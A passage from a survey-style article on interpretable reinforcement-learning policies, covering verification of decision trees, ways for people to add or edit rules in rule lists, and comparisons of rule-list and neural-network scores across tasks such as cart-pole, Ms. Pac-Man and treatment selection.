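A proof covering ten steps of cart-pole is modest when an episode lasts 200, and it also uses simplified physics. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) gets further with trees. Its verifier starts with a box containing every possible starting state and cuts it along the tree's thresholds, so that the tree takes a single action throughout each piece. It then calculates where each piece can be after one step, checks for unsafe states, and repeats the process from the new pieces. The calculated boxes are slightly too large, so a "safe" result is a proof, but an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm. The number of pieces can also grow until the computer runs out of memory.

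Tracing a failed check back several steps and training the tree further from there raised the average number of steps proved safe in cart-pole from 63.8 to at least 92.7. In a second task, where a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably gets the car to the goal within 200 steps from every starting position.

König and colleagues also found that a high score is weak evidence of safety. None of the cart-pole trees that scored near the maximum passed the check for all 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. Some of these failures could be false alarms, but a good average score can't replace the check.

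Proofs of this kind are also possible for networks. The 2025 verification contest included nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables and the equations of motion built into the network. The verifier has to prove that a step from any state in a safe region ends in that region. An agent that starts there then stays safe forever, so the verifier only has to check one step instead of whole trajectories. The same method works for a rule list if someone can find a suitable region.

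Checking a tree in place of the network it imitates is riskier. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees that match their networks' decisions 97.9% of the time. The researchers proved safety properties of the trees and then ran simulations of the networks, in which the results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. The simulations are encouraging but don't prove that the networks are safe, because the networks still disagree with the trees on about one decision in fifty, and those could include the dangerous ones. The guarantee holds only if the tree itself controls the agent.

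## How easily can people add their own knowledge to a rule list?

Writing a new rule takes a minute, but working out how it affects the rest of the list can take much longer. Szita and Lőrincz conclude that human knowledge is easy to add to their policies, and later experiments partly support this conclusion. The best results come when people write the rules and a learning program chooses which ones to use. Direct edits have also worked in small cases, though hardly anyone except researchers has tried them.

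### What people can add

People can add their own knowledge to a rule list by choosing the observations and actions, writing candidate rules for a search to pick from, setting the rules' priorities, or editing the list after training.

People can only add rules that test observations the agent receives. Human Ms. Pac-Man players keep track of how much longer the ghosts will stay blue. Szita and Lőrincz's agent has no such timer, so nobody can give it the rule "if fewer than three seconds are left, stop chasing" without first changing the program. Rule lists have no advantage here, since people can choose a neural network's inputs just as easily.

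People can add a candidate rule without being sure it is right. Szita and Lőrincz's pool has three versions of the rule for fleeing from a nearby ghost, with thresholds of 3, 4 and 5 steps, and the search chooses among them. Four of the 42 candidates are duplicates. The pool also contains all eight rules of the list they wrote by hand, so the search could in principle have rebuilt that list. The search found better lists with these candidates than with random ones.

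### Inserting one rule

Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot wants a quiet house at night. The robot's rules deal with a low battery first, then nearby obstacles, then dirt, and its default is to drive forward. The owner connects a clock and adds the rule "if it is night, stand still".

| Where the new rule goes | What the robot does at night |
|---|---|
| At the top | stands still, even if its battery is nearly flat |
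| Below the battery rule | drives to the dock if the battery is low, otherwise stands still |
| Below the obstacle rule | also turns away from near obstacles |
| Below the dirt rule | also scrubs dirty spots |
| Below the default | exactly what it did before |

The top looks like the natural place for an important rule, but there it changes when all the others apply. The battery rule still reads "if the battery is below 15, drive to the dock", but it now works only in the daytime. In general, inserting a rule with condition c leaves the rules above it alone and shrinks the effective region of every rule i below it from Eᵢ to

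Eᵢ AND NOT c

The new rule changes a decision only where c is true, no higher rule applies, and the old action was different. The owner can therefore use a solver to check, for each lower rule with a different action, whether c and Eᵢ can both be true. One case it would find is "night, with the battery below 15", which should make the owner move the new rule down one place. *A Constructivist Approach to Rule Bases*, by Sileno, Boer and Van Engers, describes related algorithms, inspired by legal reasoning, that convert rules with priorities into a form without them and back, partly to study the impact of new rules.

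Retraining a network to correct one action can also change its decisions in many other situations, because they depend on the same weights. Editing a rule list has a more limited direct effect, but it can still change how often the other rules apply. For example, if an edit makes a robot stand still all night, the robot finds more dirt in the morning and spends more of the day scrubbing.

### Letting a program choose the rules

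In *Adaptive game AI with dynamic scripting*, Spronck, Ponsen and colleagues (2006) let a program choose among hand-written rules for computer-controlled fighters and wizards in role-playing games. Game developers already wrote the behavior of such characters as lists of rules, called scripts, but the scripts were long and players found their weak points.

In dynamic scripting, people write a pool of rules for each type of character and give each rule a priority. Before a fight, the program draws some of the rules at random, favouring those with higher weights, and sorts them by priority. In the main experiment, a fighter got 5 rules from a pool of 20 and a wizard got 10 from a pool of 50, plus default rules at the end. All weights started at 100.

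After the fight, each character receives a fitness F between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its team won, whether it survived, how healthy its team is and how much damage the team did. The weight of each rule that the character used then changes by

100 × (F − 0.3) / 0.7 if F is at least 0.3

−70 × (0.3 − F) / 0.3 if F is lower

The program spreads the opposite change over the other rules, which keeps the total constant. If a fighter uses three of its 20 rules and ends with a fitness of 0.65, each of the three gains 50 and each of the other 17 loses about 9.

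Spronck and colleagues tested this in a simulated game, with teams of two fighters and two wizards. The opposing team used one of four fixed tactics, or switched between them. The table shows the average number of fights before the learning team took a lasting lead. A lead counted as lasting if the team's average fitness over the last ten fights stayed above the opponents' for at least ten fights in a row. The lowest possible value is 10.

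| Opponents' tactic | No learning | Dynamic scripting | Dynamic scripting with better starting weights | Monte-Carlo control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | over 241 | 53 | 17 | 97 |
| Disabling | 15 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| Cursing | over 217 | 44 | 13 | 114 |
| Defensive | over 134 | 24 | 10 | 55 |
| Random choice for the team | over 125 | 51 | 12 | 122 |
| Random choice for each character | over 87 | 41 | 13 | 84 |
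| Switching after each loss | over 191 | 52 | 12 | 189 |

Learning helped against every tactic, though not much against the disabling one, which even random scripts beat quickly. Monte-Carlo control, a standard reinforcement learning method, chose from nearly the same rules but had to learn which one to use in each of 16 states, without priorities set by people. It was slower against six of the seven tactics and tied on the other.

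Spronck and colleagues gave higher starting weights to rules that often did well, which cut the average against the offensive tactic from 53 fights to 17. But they judged the rules by their record against the same seven tactics, so a developer who has to guess the good rules before any fights would probably gain less.

Adding a few bad rules does little harm, because they soon lose their weight. Spronck and colleagues acknowledge that learning can't make up for a pool of mostly bad rules.

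They also tried the method in a commercial game, *Neverwinter Nights*. They took the rules from the game's own program for controlling characters, added some more specific ones, and had the learning team fight a team run by the original program. The learning team took the lead after an average of 21 fights against one version of the game and 35 against a later version that the developers had improved. In ten further tests, it won an average of 79 out of 100 fights. This is a success for hand-written rules, but the original program was fairly easy to beat because it had to suit every kind of character. No human players took part in these experiments.

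The people writing the rules may not know the best tactics. *Knowledge acquisition for adaptive game AI* (2007), a study of dynamic scripting in a strategy game, found that tactics from an evolutionary search worked better than tactics people wrote, whether people or a program translated the evolved tactics into rules. Expert knowledge can also be difficult and costly to collect, as Toubman (2015) notes about characters in training games. Language models are another possible source of rules. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) used one to make a policy tree and tested the tree with human partners.

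### Setting the priorities

Ordering rules seems to require less human input than writing them. In *Automatic Rule Ordering for Dynamic Scripting*, Timuri, Spronck and van den Heri (2007) replaced hand-tuned rule priorities with three automatic methods. The resulting scripts were at least as effective as those with hand-tuned priorities, and some were significantly better, though learning was slightly slower.

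Ordering rules requires a different kind of knowledge from writing them. A developer can write "if my health is below 50%, try to heal myself" by thinking about only one situation, but ranking that rule means comparing it with every other rule that could apply at the same time. A pool of 20 rules has 190 pairs, and a pool of 50 has 1,225. Using three broad priority levels reduces this work, and Szita and Lőrincz found in preliminary tests that more levels did not improve their policies.

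A safety rule is an exception. If the robot must always stop for a person, its owner shouldn't let a search move that rule down the list to raise the score.

### Editing rules from a network

A person can also edit rules after a network has learned them. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, built a network whose first layer learns which conditions to join with AND and whose second layer joins those combinations with OR. After training, a program removes unnecessary connections and rounds the remaining weights to −6 or 6. For policies that always take the same action in the same situation, the program can then write the network as if-then rules and turn edited rules back into a network.

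They tested editing in a small grid world called Door Corridor. The agent sees the nine squares in front of it, and it has to turn right, open three doors and walk to the end. One run produced these rules:

- Turn right if there is no closed door ahead, the agent isn't standing in an open doorway, and the square two steps ahead is out of view.
- Go forward if there is a wall in the top right corner of the view.
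- Use the "toggle" action, which opens doors, if there is a closed door one step ahead.

Baugh and colleagues then tested two variations of the task. In one, the agent had to stop in front of the goal and toggle it, and in the other it had to stand on the goal and toggle. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed at both. For each variation, the researchers added one condition to an existing rule and wrote one new toggle rule with three conditions. The edited policies finished both tasks in the fewest possible steps without retraining.

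These rules have no order, which makes the edit slightly harder. When the agent is in front of the goal, the old rule for going forward and the new rule for toggling both apply, so the researchers also had to add an exception to the forward rule. In an ordered list, they could have resolved the conflict by putting the toggle rule first.

The rules are also harder to edit than my plain-English version might suggest.

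The network generated the conditions, which have names like a₂ and a₅, and the descriptions are one possible interpretation of them. Both edits use conditions that do not appear in the original rules, so the editor first has to work out what those conditions mean.

Rule extraction doesn't always succeed. Of 32 training runs in Door Corridor, 26 learned the task, and 25 of those produced usable rules. In the failed extraction, one action depended on three conditions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one situation the weighted total, including a constant, was about −1.3, which means "don't act". Rounding gave all three conditions the same weight, which raised the total to 6, so two actions applied at once.

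The same rounding lowers scores in harder tasks. In the card game Blackjack, the extracted rules won 40.8% of hands, compared with 42.2% for the model when it chose actions by its learned probabilities and 42.8% for an ordinary network choosing the same way. In a taxi task, the researchers could not train the model directly, so they had it imitate an ordinary network. After rounding, it failed to finish in time from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting positions.

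### Correcting a network from outside

People can also leave the network as it is and put rules in front of it. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, do this with a method called LEGIBLE:

1. Watch a trained network play 600 episodes and find rules that describe what it does or avoids, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north".
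2. Extend each rule with human knowledge about the task. In Pac-Man, what holds for north should also hold for the other three directions. In driving, a rule about one nearby car should hold for the others.
3. Make the network follow each extended set of rules and test whether its average reward rises significantly.
4. Combine the sets that help, keeping each one only if it raises the reward further.

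If the rules call for exactly one action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the network picks the best action that the rules don't block. The table gives average rewards for six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. The last two columns show how often a single set of rules helped, compared with sets of random rules.

| Environment | Network alone | Network trained twice as long | Network with rules | Extended rule sets that helped | Random rule sets that helped |
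|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1,024 | 1,018 | 1,269 | 13% | 1% |
| Small maze, no power dots | 451 | 448 | 636 | 11% | 3% |
| Medium maze | 1,340 | 1,371 | 1,601 | 8% | 4% |
| Medium maze, no power dots | 841 | 789 | 1,050 | 9% | 0% |
| Original maze | 1,591 | 1,552 | 2,014 | 16% | 0% |
| Original maze, no power dots | 785 | 796 | 1,195 | 14% | 3% |
| Highway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 | 5% | 14% |
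| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 | 12% | 20% |
| Merging | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 | 16% | 24% |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 12% | 0% |
| Roundabout | 361 | 499 | 777 | 11% | 6% |

Average reward rose in all eleven environments, though the gain in the intersection environment is so small that it could be noise. Pac-Man provides strong evidence that human knowledge helps, since longer training barely improved results and random rules rarely did. The useful rules were often obvious. For example, some networks had learned not to walk into a wall in one direction but still did so in others.

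The driving results are harder to attribute to human knowledge. In three of the five tasks, random rules helped more often than the extended ones, including the fast highway task, where the reward quadrupled. The networks may have performed so poorly that many kinds of interference improved them. Tappler and colleagues did not combine the helpful random rules in the same way, so nobody knows how much those rules would have raised the reward.

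The corrected agent is close to a rule list whose default action is the network's choice. An auditor can read the rules but still knows little about what the agent does when none applies. The agent can also take a blocked action if another rule calls for it, or if the rules block every action, in which case it picks one at random. Someone who wants a guarantee that blocked actions are never taken has to change both behaviors.

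### Editing a teammate

In most of these experiments, researchers edited policies they had designed themselves. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) had ordinary participants do the editing. Fifty people each played with a computer partner in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players make and deliver soups together. Each person played four games in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the partners to pass items to each other, while in the other they could cook separately but earned more by combining ingredients.

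The researchers split people into five groups of ten. One group could edit their partner's decision tree between games, changing its tests, its actions and the probability of each action. In a second group, the program retrained the tree for five minutes between games. A third group played with a fixed tree they could see, and a fourth played with the same tree without seeing it. The fifth played with a neural network.

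With simulated teammates, the neural partner started well ahead of the trees, averaging 403 points to their 315 in the first kitchen and 295 to their 171 in the second. After pruning, the trees had only two and three endpoints.

In the kitchen with the barrier, people with the neural partner reached significantly higher best scores than every other group, although several editors beat the neural group's best score in their third or fourth game. In the other kitchen, the editors did significantly better than people with the fixed tree. The neural group's lead over the editors there was not significant, but with ten people per group, that doesn't show that the two were equally good. Just seeing the tree gave no measurable benefit.

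Editing therefore recovered some of the score the tree had lost, at least in one kitchen. But no group came near the 408 points that two simple hand-written programs earned there by sharing ingredients. Ratings of the editing tool ranged from good to poor. People who knew decision trees well improved more. Experience also mattered in an earlier Minecraft experiment by Paleja's group. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports that novices in that experiment performed better when they saw the agent's status, but not when they saw its full decision tree.

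### Thousands of rules

All these policies are small enough for one person to read. XCON, originally called R1, shows what happens when people keep adding rules for years. It configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, whose factories used it regularly from January 1980. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how it took a customer's order and worked out which parts were missing and how to arrange about 90 components.

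*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, or more than eight a day. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, so the company developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it. XCON was not a first-match list, so its problems don't carry over exactly. Still, its maintainers could evidently add knowledge for years, though each addition increased the number of rules that later ones could interact with.

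Adding knowledge to a rule list is difficult partly because the order of rules and tests can contain knowledge that nobody wrote down. William Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) describes this problem in MYCIN, a program that diagnosed infections. One MYCIN rule, for alcoholic patients with meningitis, checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism. The order keeps the program from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic, but the rule doesn't state that reason. A maintainer who swapped the two tests would leave the rule logically the same, but the program would start asking that question about small children.

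Clancey argued for writing such reasons down. The cleaning robot's owner could note next to the night rule that it has to stay below the battery rule because the robot must be able to reach its dock at night.

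## How much score does a rule list give up against a neural network?

In the closest comparison, readable rule lists scored far below neural networks on three tasks and far above them on a fourth. Later readable policies have often scored about as well as networks, but mostly on tasks that one rule or a lookup table can solve, or with a network still computing the rules' inputs. None of these studies reports scores for both a short list and a strong network on the same hard task, so it is still unclear how much score a rule list gives up there.

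### Soft rules and sharp rules

Silva and colleagues trained rule lists, decision trees and networks with the same learning algorithm on four tasks: cart-pole, wildfire tracking, the small StarCraft II battle and lunar lander.

Sharp yes-or-no tests are hard to train this way. The algorithm nudges a policy's numbers in whichever direction raises the reward, but a small nudge to a threshold usually changes no decision at all, so the algorithm can't tell which direction is better. Silva and colleagues therefore start with *soft* rules, whose conditions hold to some degree between 0 and 1:

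μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here x is the list of readings, β·x is a weighted sum of them and φ is the threshold. The number α controls how steeply the degree climbs from 0 to 1 around the threshold. Each rule also has a probability for every action. In a list with two rules and a default, the probability of an action is

μ₁p₁ + (1 − μ₁)μ₂p₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)p₀

where p₁, p₂ and p₀ are that action's probabilities under rule 1, rule 2 and the default. This is a gradual version of first-match order, since rule 2 counts only to the extent that its own condition holds and rule 1's doesn't. Suppose μ₁ is 0.7 and μ₂ is 0.6. Rule 1 then has 70% of the influence, rule 2 has 18% and the default has 12%. If their probabilities for "push right" are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, the agent pushes right with probability 0.726.

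The learning algorithm matters too. Silva and colleagues studied a toy problem with four positions in a row and a single threshold to learn, whose correct value is 2.5. With Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action brings, the average update is zero at five thresholds, only one of which is correct. With a *policy gradient* method, which adjusts the action probabilities directly, the average update is zero only at about 2.465. Silva and colleagues used PPO, a policy gradient method, for all their agents.

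After training, they turn each soft rule into a readable one:

1. Keep the reading with the largest weight and drop the others.
2. Divide the threshold by that weight, so that the rule compares the raw reading with a number.
3. Replace the gradual condition with a yes-or-no test.
4. Keep only the rule's most probable action.

For example, a soft rule centred on 0.9 × angle + 0.8 × speed = 0.36 becomes "angle above 0.4", which drops speed even though it had almost as much weight as angle.

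The table shows average rewards, with the spread after the ± sign. Wildfire rewards are negative because they measure how far the drones are from the fires.

| Policy | Cart-pole | Lunar lander | Wildfire tracking | StarCraft II battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 ± 0 | 87.7 ± 21.3 | −86.7 ± 9.0 | 6.6 ± 1.2 |
| Soft rule list | 500 ± 0 | 84.5 ± 13.6 | −32.3 ± 4.8 | 11.3 ± 1.4 |
| Readable rule list | 414.4 ± 63.9 | −78.4 ± 32.2 | −39.8 ± 1.8 | 0.7 ± 1.3 |
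| Readable tree | 499.5 ± 0.8 | −88 ± 20.4 | −36.4 ± 2.6 | 4.2 ± 1.6 |

The readable rule list scores 17% lower than the neural network in cart-pole, 166 points lower in lunar lander and about 90% lower in StarCraft. It does better only in wildfire tracking, where its penalty is less than half the network's.

Silva and colleagues write in their abstract that their approach "equals or outperforms a neural network on all domains". This is roughly true of the soft versions, but a soft list isn't readable. In the wildfire list, each of the 32 rules weighs all six readings, and every rule has some influence on every decision, so there is no first match for an auditor to find. Silva and colleagues also mention in the abstract readable trees that earn up to seven times the reward, but they are comparing these with ordinary decision trees fitted to recorded decisions, which averaged only 66.3 in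 cart-pole.

The networks were not very strong either. In cart-pole and lunar lander, the best network in each had no hidden layers, so it only computed weighted sums of the readings. The lunar lander network scored 87.7, well short of the 200 points usually counted as solving the task. In wildfire tracking, the best network had eight hidden layers of only six units each. A wider network might have done better, so the rule list's win there is weaker evidence than it looks.

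The losses may also be larger than necessary. Silva and colleagues picked each list for its score as a soft list and converted it afterwards. Another soft list might have scored slightly lower but lost less when converted.

### Three tasks that need one rule

Shahnazari and colleagues search for sharp rules directly, so their method, BASIL, needs no conversion. The user sets the maximum number of rules, and the search then runs as follows:

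1. Generate 200 random lists.
2. Play five episodes with each list and subtract a penalty for every test it contains from its average reward.
3. Sort the lists by length and average threshold, and keep the best one of each kind. This stops a single successful design from crowding out all the others.
4. Breed new lists from the best quarter by joining the first rules of one parent to the later rules of another. Some of the new lists also get a random change to a test, an action or the number of rules.
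5. Repeat for up to 500 generations, or stop early if a list is close to optimal.

They compared the results with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard neural method based on Q-learning. The tasks were cart-pole, *mountain car*, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and *acrobot*, in which a two-part pendulum has to swing its tip up to a target height. In the last two, the score drops by one point at each time step.

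| Task | Rules in the printed list | What the list amounts to | List | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1 | push right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30, otherwise left | 500 | 500 |
| Mountain car | 5 | push right if the car is moving right, otherwise left | −88.7 | −108.2 |
| Acrobot | 3 | turn the joint one way if its velocity is above 0 and the upper part's is below 0.5, otherwise the other way | −75.1 | −94.2 |

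Silva and colleagues' readable list scored 414.4 on cart-pole with two rules of one test each. Two such rules are enough to write BASIL's perfect policy: push left if the angle is at most −0.02, push left if the angular velocity is at most −0.30, and otherwise push right. A list of that length can therefore score 500, but their conversion didn't produce one that does.

The other two lists are much simpler than they look. In mountain car, rule 1 pushes right whenever the car is moving right. Rule 2 pushes left if the car's position is between 0.30 and 0.60, unless the car is rolling left at the top speed of 0.07. A car that has just turned back below the flag can't reach that speed so soon. Rule 3 pushes right at positions above 0.30, but rule 2 already covers nearly all of them. Rule 4 pushes left at any position below 0.60, which covers everything else, so the agent never reaches rule 5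 or the default.

In the standard version of acrobot, the first rule can never apply, because it requires the sine of an angle to be below −4 and a sine can't go below −1. The third rule has the same action as the default. Only the second rule therefore affects what the policy does, although Shahnazari and colleagues describe each of the three as a distinct "behavioral motif".

The rule list's mountain car score is probably too high. In the standard version, the car starts at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4. From −0.4, the one-rule policy swings left once and then reaches the flag, but from −0.6 it has to swing left twice, which takes much longer. The search judged each list on only five episodes, so a list could win because it happened to get favourable starts. The reported scores come from single "typical" runs, with no measure of spread. The DQN scores may be too low, because training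 seems to have stopped soon after the network passed the usual threshold for success.

These results show that a readable policy need not score lower than a neural network when a task has a simple solution. But if one rule with one or two tests is enough to solve these tasks, they can't show how well a rule list performs when the right action depends on many things at once.

### Rules that add up

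Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, give each action its own set of ten rules. A rule has a condition and a weight. The agent adds up the weights of all the rules whose conditions hold, separately for each action, and takes the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = sum of the weights of action a's rules that apply in state s

The total estimates the future reward. During training, the program improves these estimates by repeatedly removing the rule with the smallest weight, adding the new rule that best reduces the remaining error, and recalculating all the weights.

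Yang and colleagues tested their rule lists on mountain car, blackjack, cliff walking, a taxi task and three sizes of a delivery task called Postman. Averaged over ten runs, the rules came close to or beat the best of three neural methods on every task except the taxi one, where the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The rules averaged −21.5 on that task, compared with 3.3 for DQN. They attribute this gap to the fixed number of rules. They also write that their method performed comparably to PPO on the taxi task, but PPO did far worse, with −64.1.

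A lookup table, which stores a separate estimate for each state and action, scored at least as well as the rules on five of the seven tasks and only slightly lower on the other two. In the taxi task it scored 10.6, well above DQN. Tasks that suit a lookup table this well are not a demanding test for neural networks, so matching a network on them is only weak evidence that rule lists can match networks on harder tasks.

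Mountain car also shows that a neural network's score can vary widely between experiments. On the same version of the task, DQN averaged −147.5 in Yang and colleagues' experiment and −108.2 in the BASIL experiment. Yang and colleagues' rules averaged −147.7, which is 0.2 points below their own DQN but 39.5 points below the one in the BASIL experiment.

In the mountain car experiment, adding rules did not reliably improve performance. Of the four rule-list sizes tested, ten rules per action gave the highest average reward, while fifty gave the highest success rate.

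Summed rules are harder to audit than a first-match list. In Yang and colleagues' blackjack policy, one rule adds 0.349 to the value of sticking if the player's total is at least 20. Another subtracts 0.538 if the dealer shows 9 or more and the player has between 8 and 20. Both apply when the player has 20 and the dealer shows 10. Yang and colleagues read the negative weight as a hint that another card might be better, but neither rule alone determines the action. For a hand without a usable ace, a reader has to check ten rules for sticking and nine for hitting, add up the weights for each action and compare the totals.

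With summed rules, several rules can jointly determine an action, and a rule may change the action in one situation but not in another where its condition also holds. Changing a weight is risky because its effect also depends on how close the totals were. The sum works much like the last layer of a neural network, except that its inputs are readable conditions.

### Imitating a Mario player

*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) distilled a network that plays one level of a Mario game into a rule list. The agent should collect red coins and avoid green and blue ones. It sees a 10-by-10 grid of squares around Mario, each with one of 24 possible contents, and presses one of five buttons or none.

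They recorded the trained network for 50 episodes. In many situations it considered two or more actions about equally good, so they accepted any action with at least 90% of the top action's probability as a correct answer. This gives the rule learner, an extended version of an older program called CN2, more freedom to find short rules. CN2 rates a candidate rule by

share of cases covered × (accuracy on those cases − share of all cases where the action is correct)

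If an action is correct in 60% of all cases, a rule that chooses it in 20% of cases and is right in 90% of those scores 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.06. The formula gives higher scores to rules that cover many cases and are more accurate than always choosing that action.

In a simple test on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the top right corner, two rules summed up the network's policy: go right until the last column, then go up. These rules did not account for a patch of mud near the centre, so the researchers added a second step that corrects rules that hurt the score. The corrected list had seven rules and avoided the mud.

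In Mario, the first step produced ten rules, counting the default. One makes the agent move right if there is a brick at one position and a red coin at another. Seven make it press the jump button, including the default and the rule just before it, so that earlier rule has no effect. An agent that follows this list plays badly, because Mario also has to move right to finish the level.

In the second step, Coppens and colleagues let the network play and recorded every moment when its action differed from the one the rules prescribed. They added these moments to the training data of the rule responsible and reran the rule learner. In 50 test episodes, the refined list's scores largely overlapped with the network's.

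The refined list plays well, but it is harder to read than the short, readable list, which plays badly. The only refined rule printed in the paper has seven conditions, four of which only exclude something, such as a red coin or a blue coin at a given position. The paper doesn't report how many refined rules there are, how often they agree with the network or what the average scores were.

Coppens and colleagues suggest reading the ten general rules first and the refinements afterwards. That could work if readers remember that the general rules don't describe good play. An auditor who stopped after the first ten would misunderstand what the agent does.

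### Ms. Pac-Man since 2007

Neural players have improved a lot since 2007, but their scores on the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man can't be compared with the rule lists' 8,186 points, because those lists played only one level of a different program and used hand-made observations and modules.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) compares readable and neural policies within the Atari version. The networks first turn the screen images into 16 numbers, then choose an action from them. The researchers recorded 1,000 episodes for each of three neural methods and trained decision trees and two kinds of regression to pick the networks' actions from the same 16 numbers.

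The trees matched the returns of PPO and DQN almost exactly in Ms. Pac-Man. In RoadRunner, another Atari game, they earned 102.7% of PPO's return and 98.9% of DQN's. The agent trained with the third method, A2C, pressed the same button throughout both games, so a tree can copy it trivially and the comparison is meaningless.

But the trees replace only the last part of the network. In one traced decision, the tree checks in turn whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97, and feature 11 is at most 20.08, then selects action 7. A person can easily follow these steps without knowing whether the agent is running from a ghost.

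Lunar lander is a better test of readability because its inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle. The trees did worse here, earning 81.8% of PPO's return, 55.0% of A2C's and 45.6% of DQN's. These percentages depend on how well each network played. A simple logistic regression that imitated DQN earned 198.4% of DQN's return, which suggests that DQN played badly.

Agreement with the network is also a poor guide to the score. In lunar lander, the tree chose the same action as DQN in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression did so in 73.0%, but the logistic regression earned more than four times the return. *ReShap* therefore treats return as the main measure.

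An earlier method by two of the same researchers needs much less data for the imitation itself. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, group the recorded states by how much each of the 16 features contributed to the decision, with one group for each of the nine actions. They then pick a state on the border between each pair of groups, which gives 36 states, and fit a tree to the network's actions in those states. In Ms. Pac-Man, this tree scored slightly more than PPO and slightly less than DQN and A2C. The PPO network was probably not playing very well if a tree fitted to 36 examples could outscore it. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that their features have no explicit meaning.

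The way rewards are counted is another reason for caution. Both studies clip rewards during training, replacing every positive reward with 1, so a dot counts as much as a ghost. On the level that the 2007 rule lists played, ghosts bring 86% of the possible points, but they would bring only 8% if every item counted as 1. Training this way does little to reward hunting ghosts, which mattered most in 2007. The reported returns probably use the same clipped rewards, in which case they would hardly show whether a network hunts ghosts well.

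### Lists for choosing treatments

Medicine has its own version of the problem, in which the policy chooses a treatment and the score is how well patients do. Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2015), in *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes*, learn short first-match lists whose conditions use at most two patient characteristics each. Their list for chronic depression, learned from a clinical trial, has two rules and a default:

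1. If the patient's somatic anxiety score is above 1 and the retardation score (for slowed thought and movement) is above 2, prescribe the drug nefazodone.
2. Otherwise, if the Hamilton anxiety score is above 23 and the sleep disturbance score is above 2, recommend psychotherapy.
3. Otherwise, recommend both.

Researchers can't replay patients as they replay a game. They have to estimate how patients would have done under the list from records of people who received various treatments. Zhang and colleagues start with a statistical model that predicts each patient's outcome under the recommended treatment. If the patient really received that treatment, they correct the prediction:

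predicted outcome + (actual outcome − predicted outcome) / probability of receiving that treatment

Suppose a trial assigns three treatments with equal probability. The model predicts an improvement of 10 points under the recommended treatment, but patients who receive it improve by 12. Each of them counts as 10 + 2 / (1/3) = 16, and the other two thirds count as 10. The average is 12, so the correction makes up for the model's error. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the treatment probabilities are right.

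The loss from using a short list is the difference between the best possible policy's average outcome and the list's. Both averages have to be estimated, so a small loss is hard to tell from zero. The treatment probabilities are known in a randomised trial, but in ordinary medical records, doctors may have chosen a treatment for unrecorded reasons, which can make the estimate wrong in either direction.

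Lakkaraju and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes Using Markov Decision Processes*, learned lists from such records, for asthma treatment and for bail decisions. Their search maximises

λ₁ × average outcome − λ₂ × average cost of tests − λ₃ × average cost of treatment

where the three weights set how much each part counts. They report better outcomes at much lower cost than the existing methods they compared.

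First-match order helps keep the cost of tests down. The printed asthma list has five rules and a default. A patient who matches the first rule needs only three pieces of information: a breathing test, a history of asthma and the severity of the cough. A patient who reaches the default needs eleven. A game-playing agent gets all its readings for free, so a policy is no worse for using more of them. In a clinic, a model that always needs all eleven could be the worse choice even if it predicts slightly better.

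### The scores side by side

The table leaves out the treatment lists because their outcomes are estimates, not scores. Higher is better in every row, and the rule counts exclude defaults. For Yang and colleagues, the neural score is the best of the three methods' scores. Scores are comparable only within a row, even when two rows name the same task.

| Study | Task | Number of rules | Readable score | Neural score |
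|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Cart-pole | 2 | 414.4 | 500 |
| | Lunar lander | 16 | −78.4 | 87.7 |
| | Wildfire tracking | 32 | −39.8 | −86.7 |
| | StarCraft II battle | 8 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Shahnazari and colleagues | Cart-pole | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| | Mountain car | 5 | −88.7 | −108.2 |
| | Acrobot | 3 | −75.1 | −94.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Mountain car | 10 per action, summed | −147.7 | −147.5 |
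| | Cliff walk | 10 per action, summed | −13.0 | −13.0 |
| | Taxi | 10 per action, summed | −21.5 | 3.3 |
| | Blackjack | 10 per action, summed | 0.464 | 0.464 |
| | Postman, 4 by 4 | 10 per action, summed | 34.3 | 24.5 |
| | Postman, 5 by 5 | 10 per action, summed | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| | Postman, 7 by 7 | 10 per action, summed | 28.6 | 27.3 |
| Coppens and colleagues | Mario, first list | 9 | poor, no figure | no average given |
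| | Mario, refined list | not given | similar to the network | no average given |
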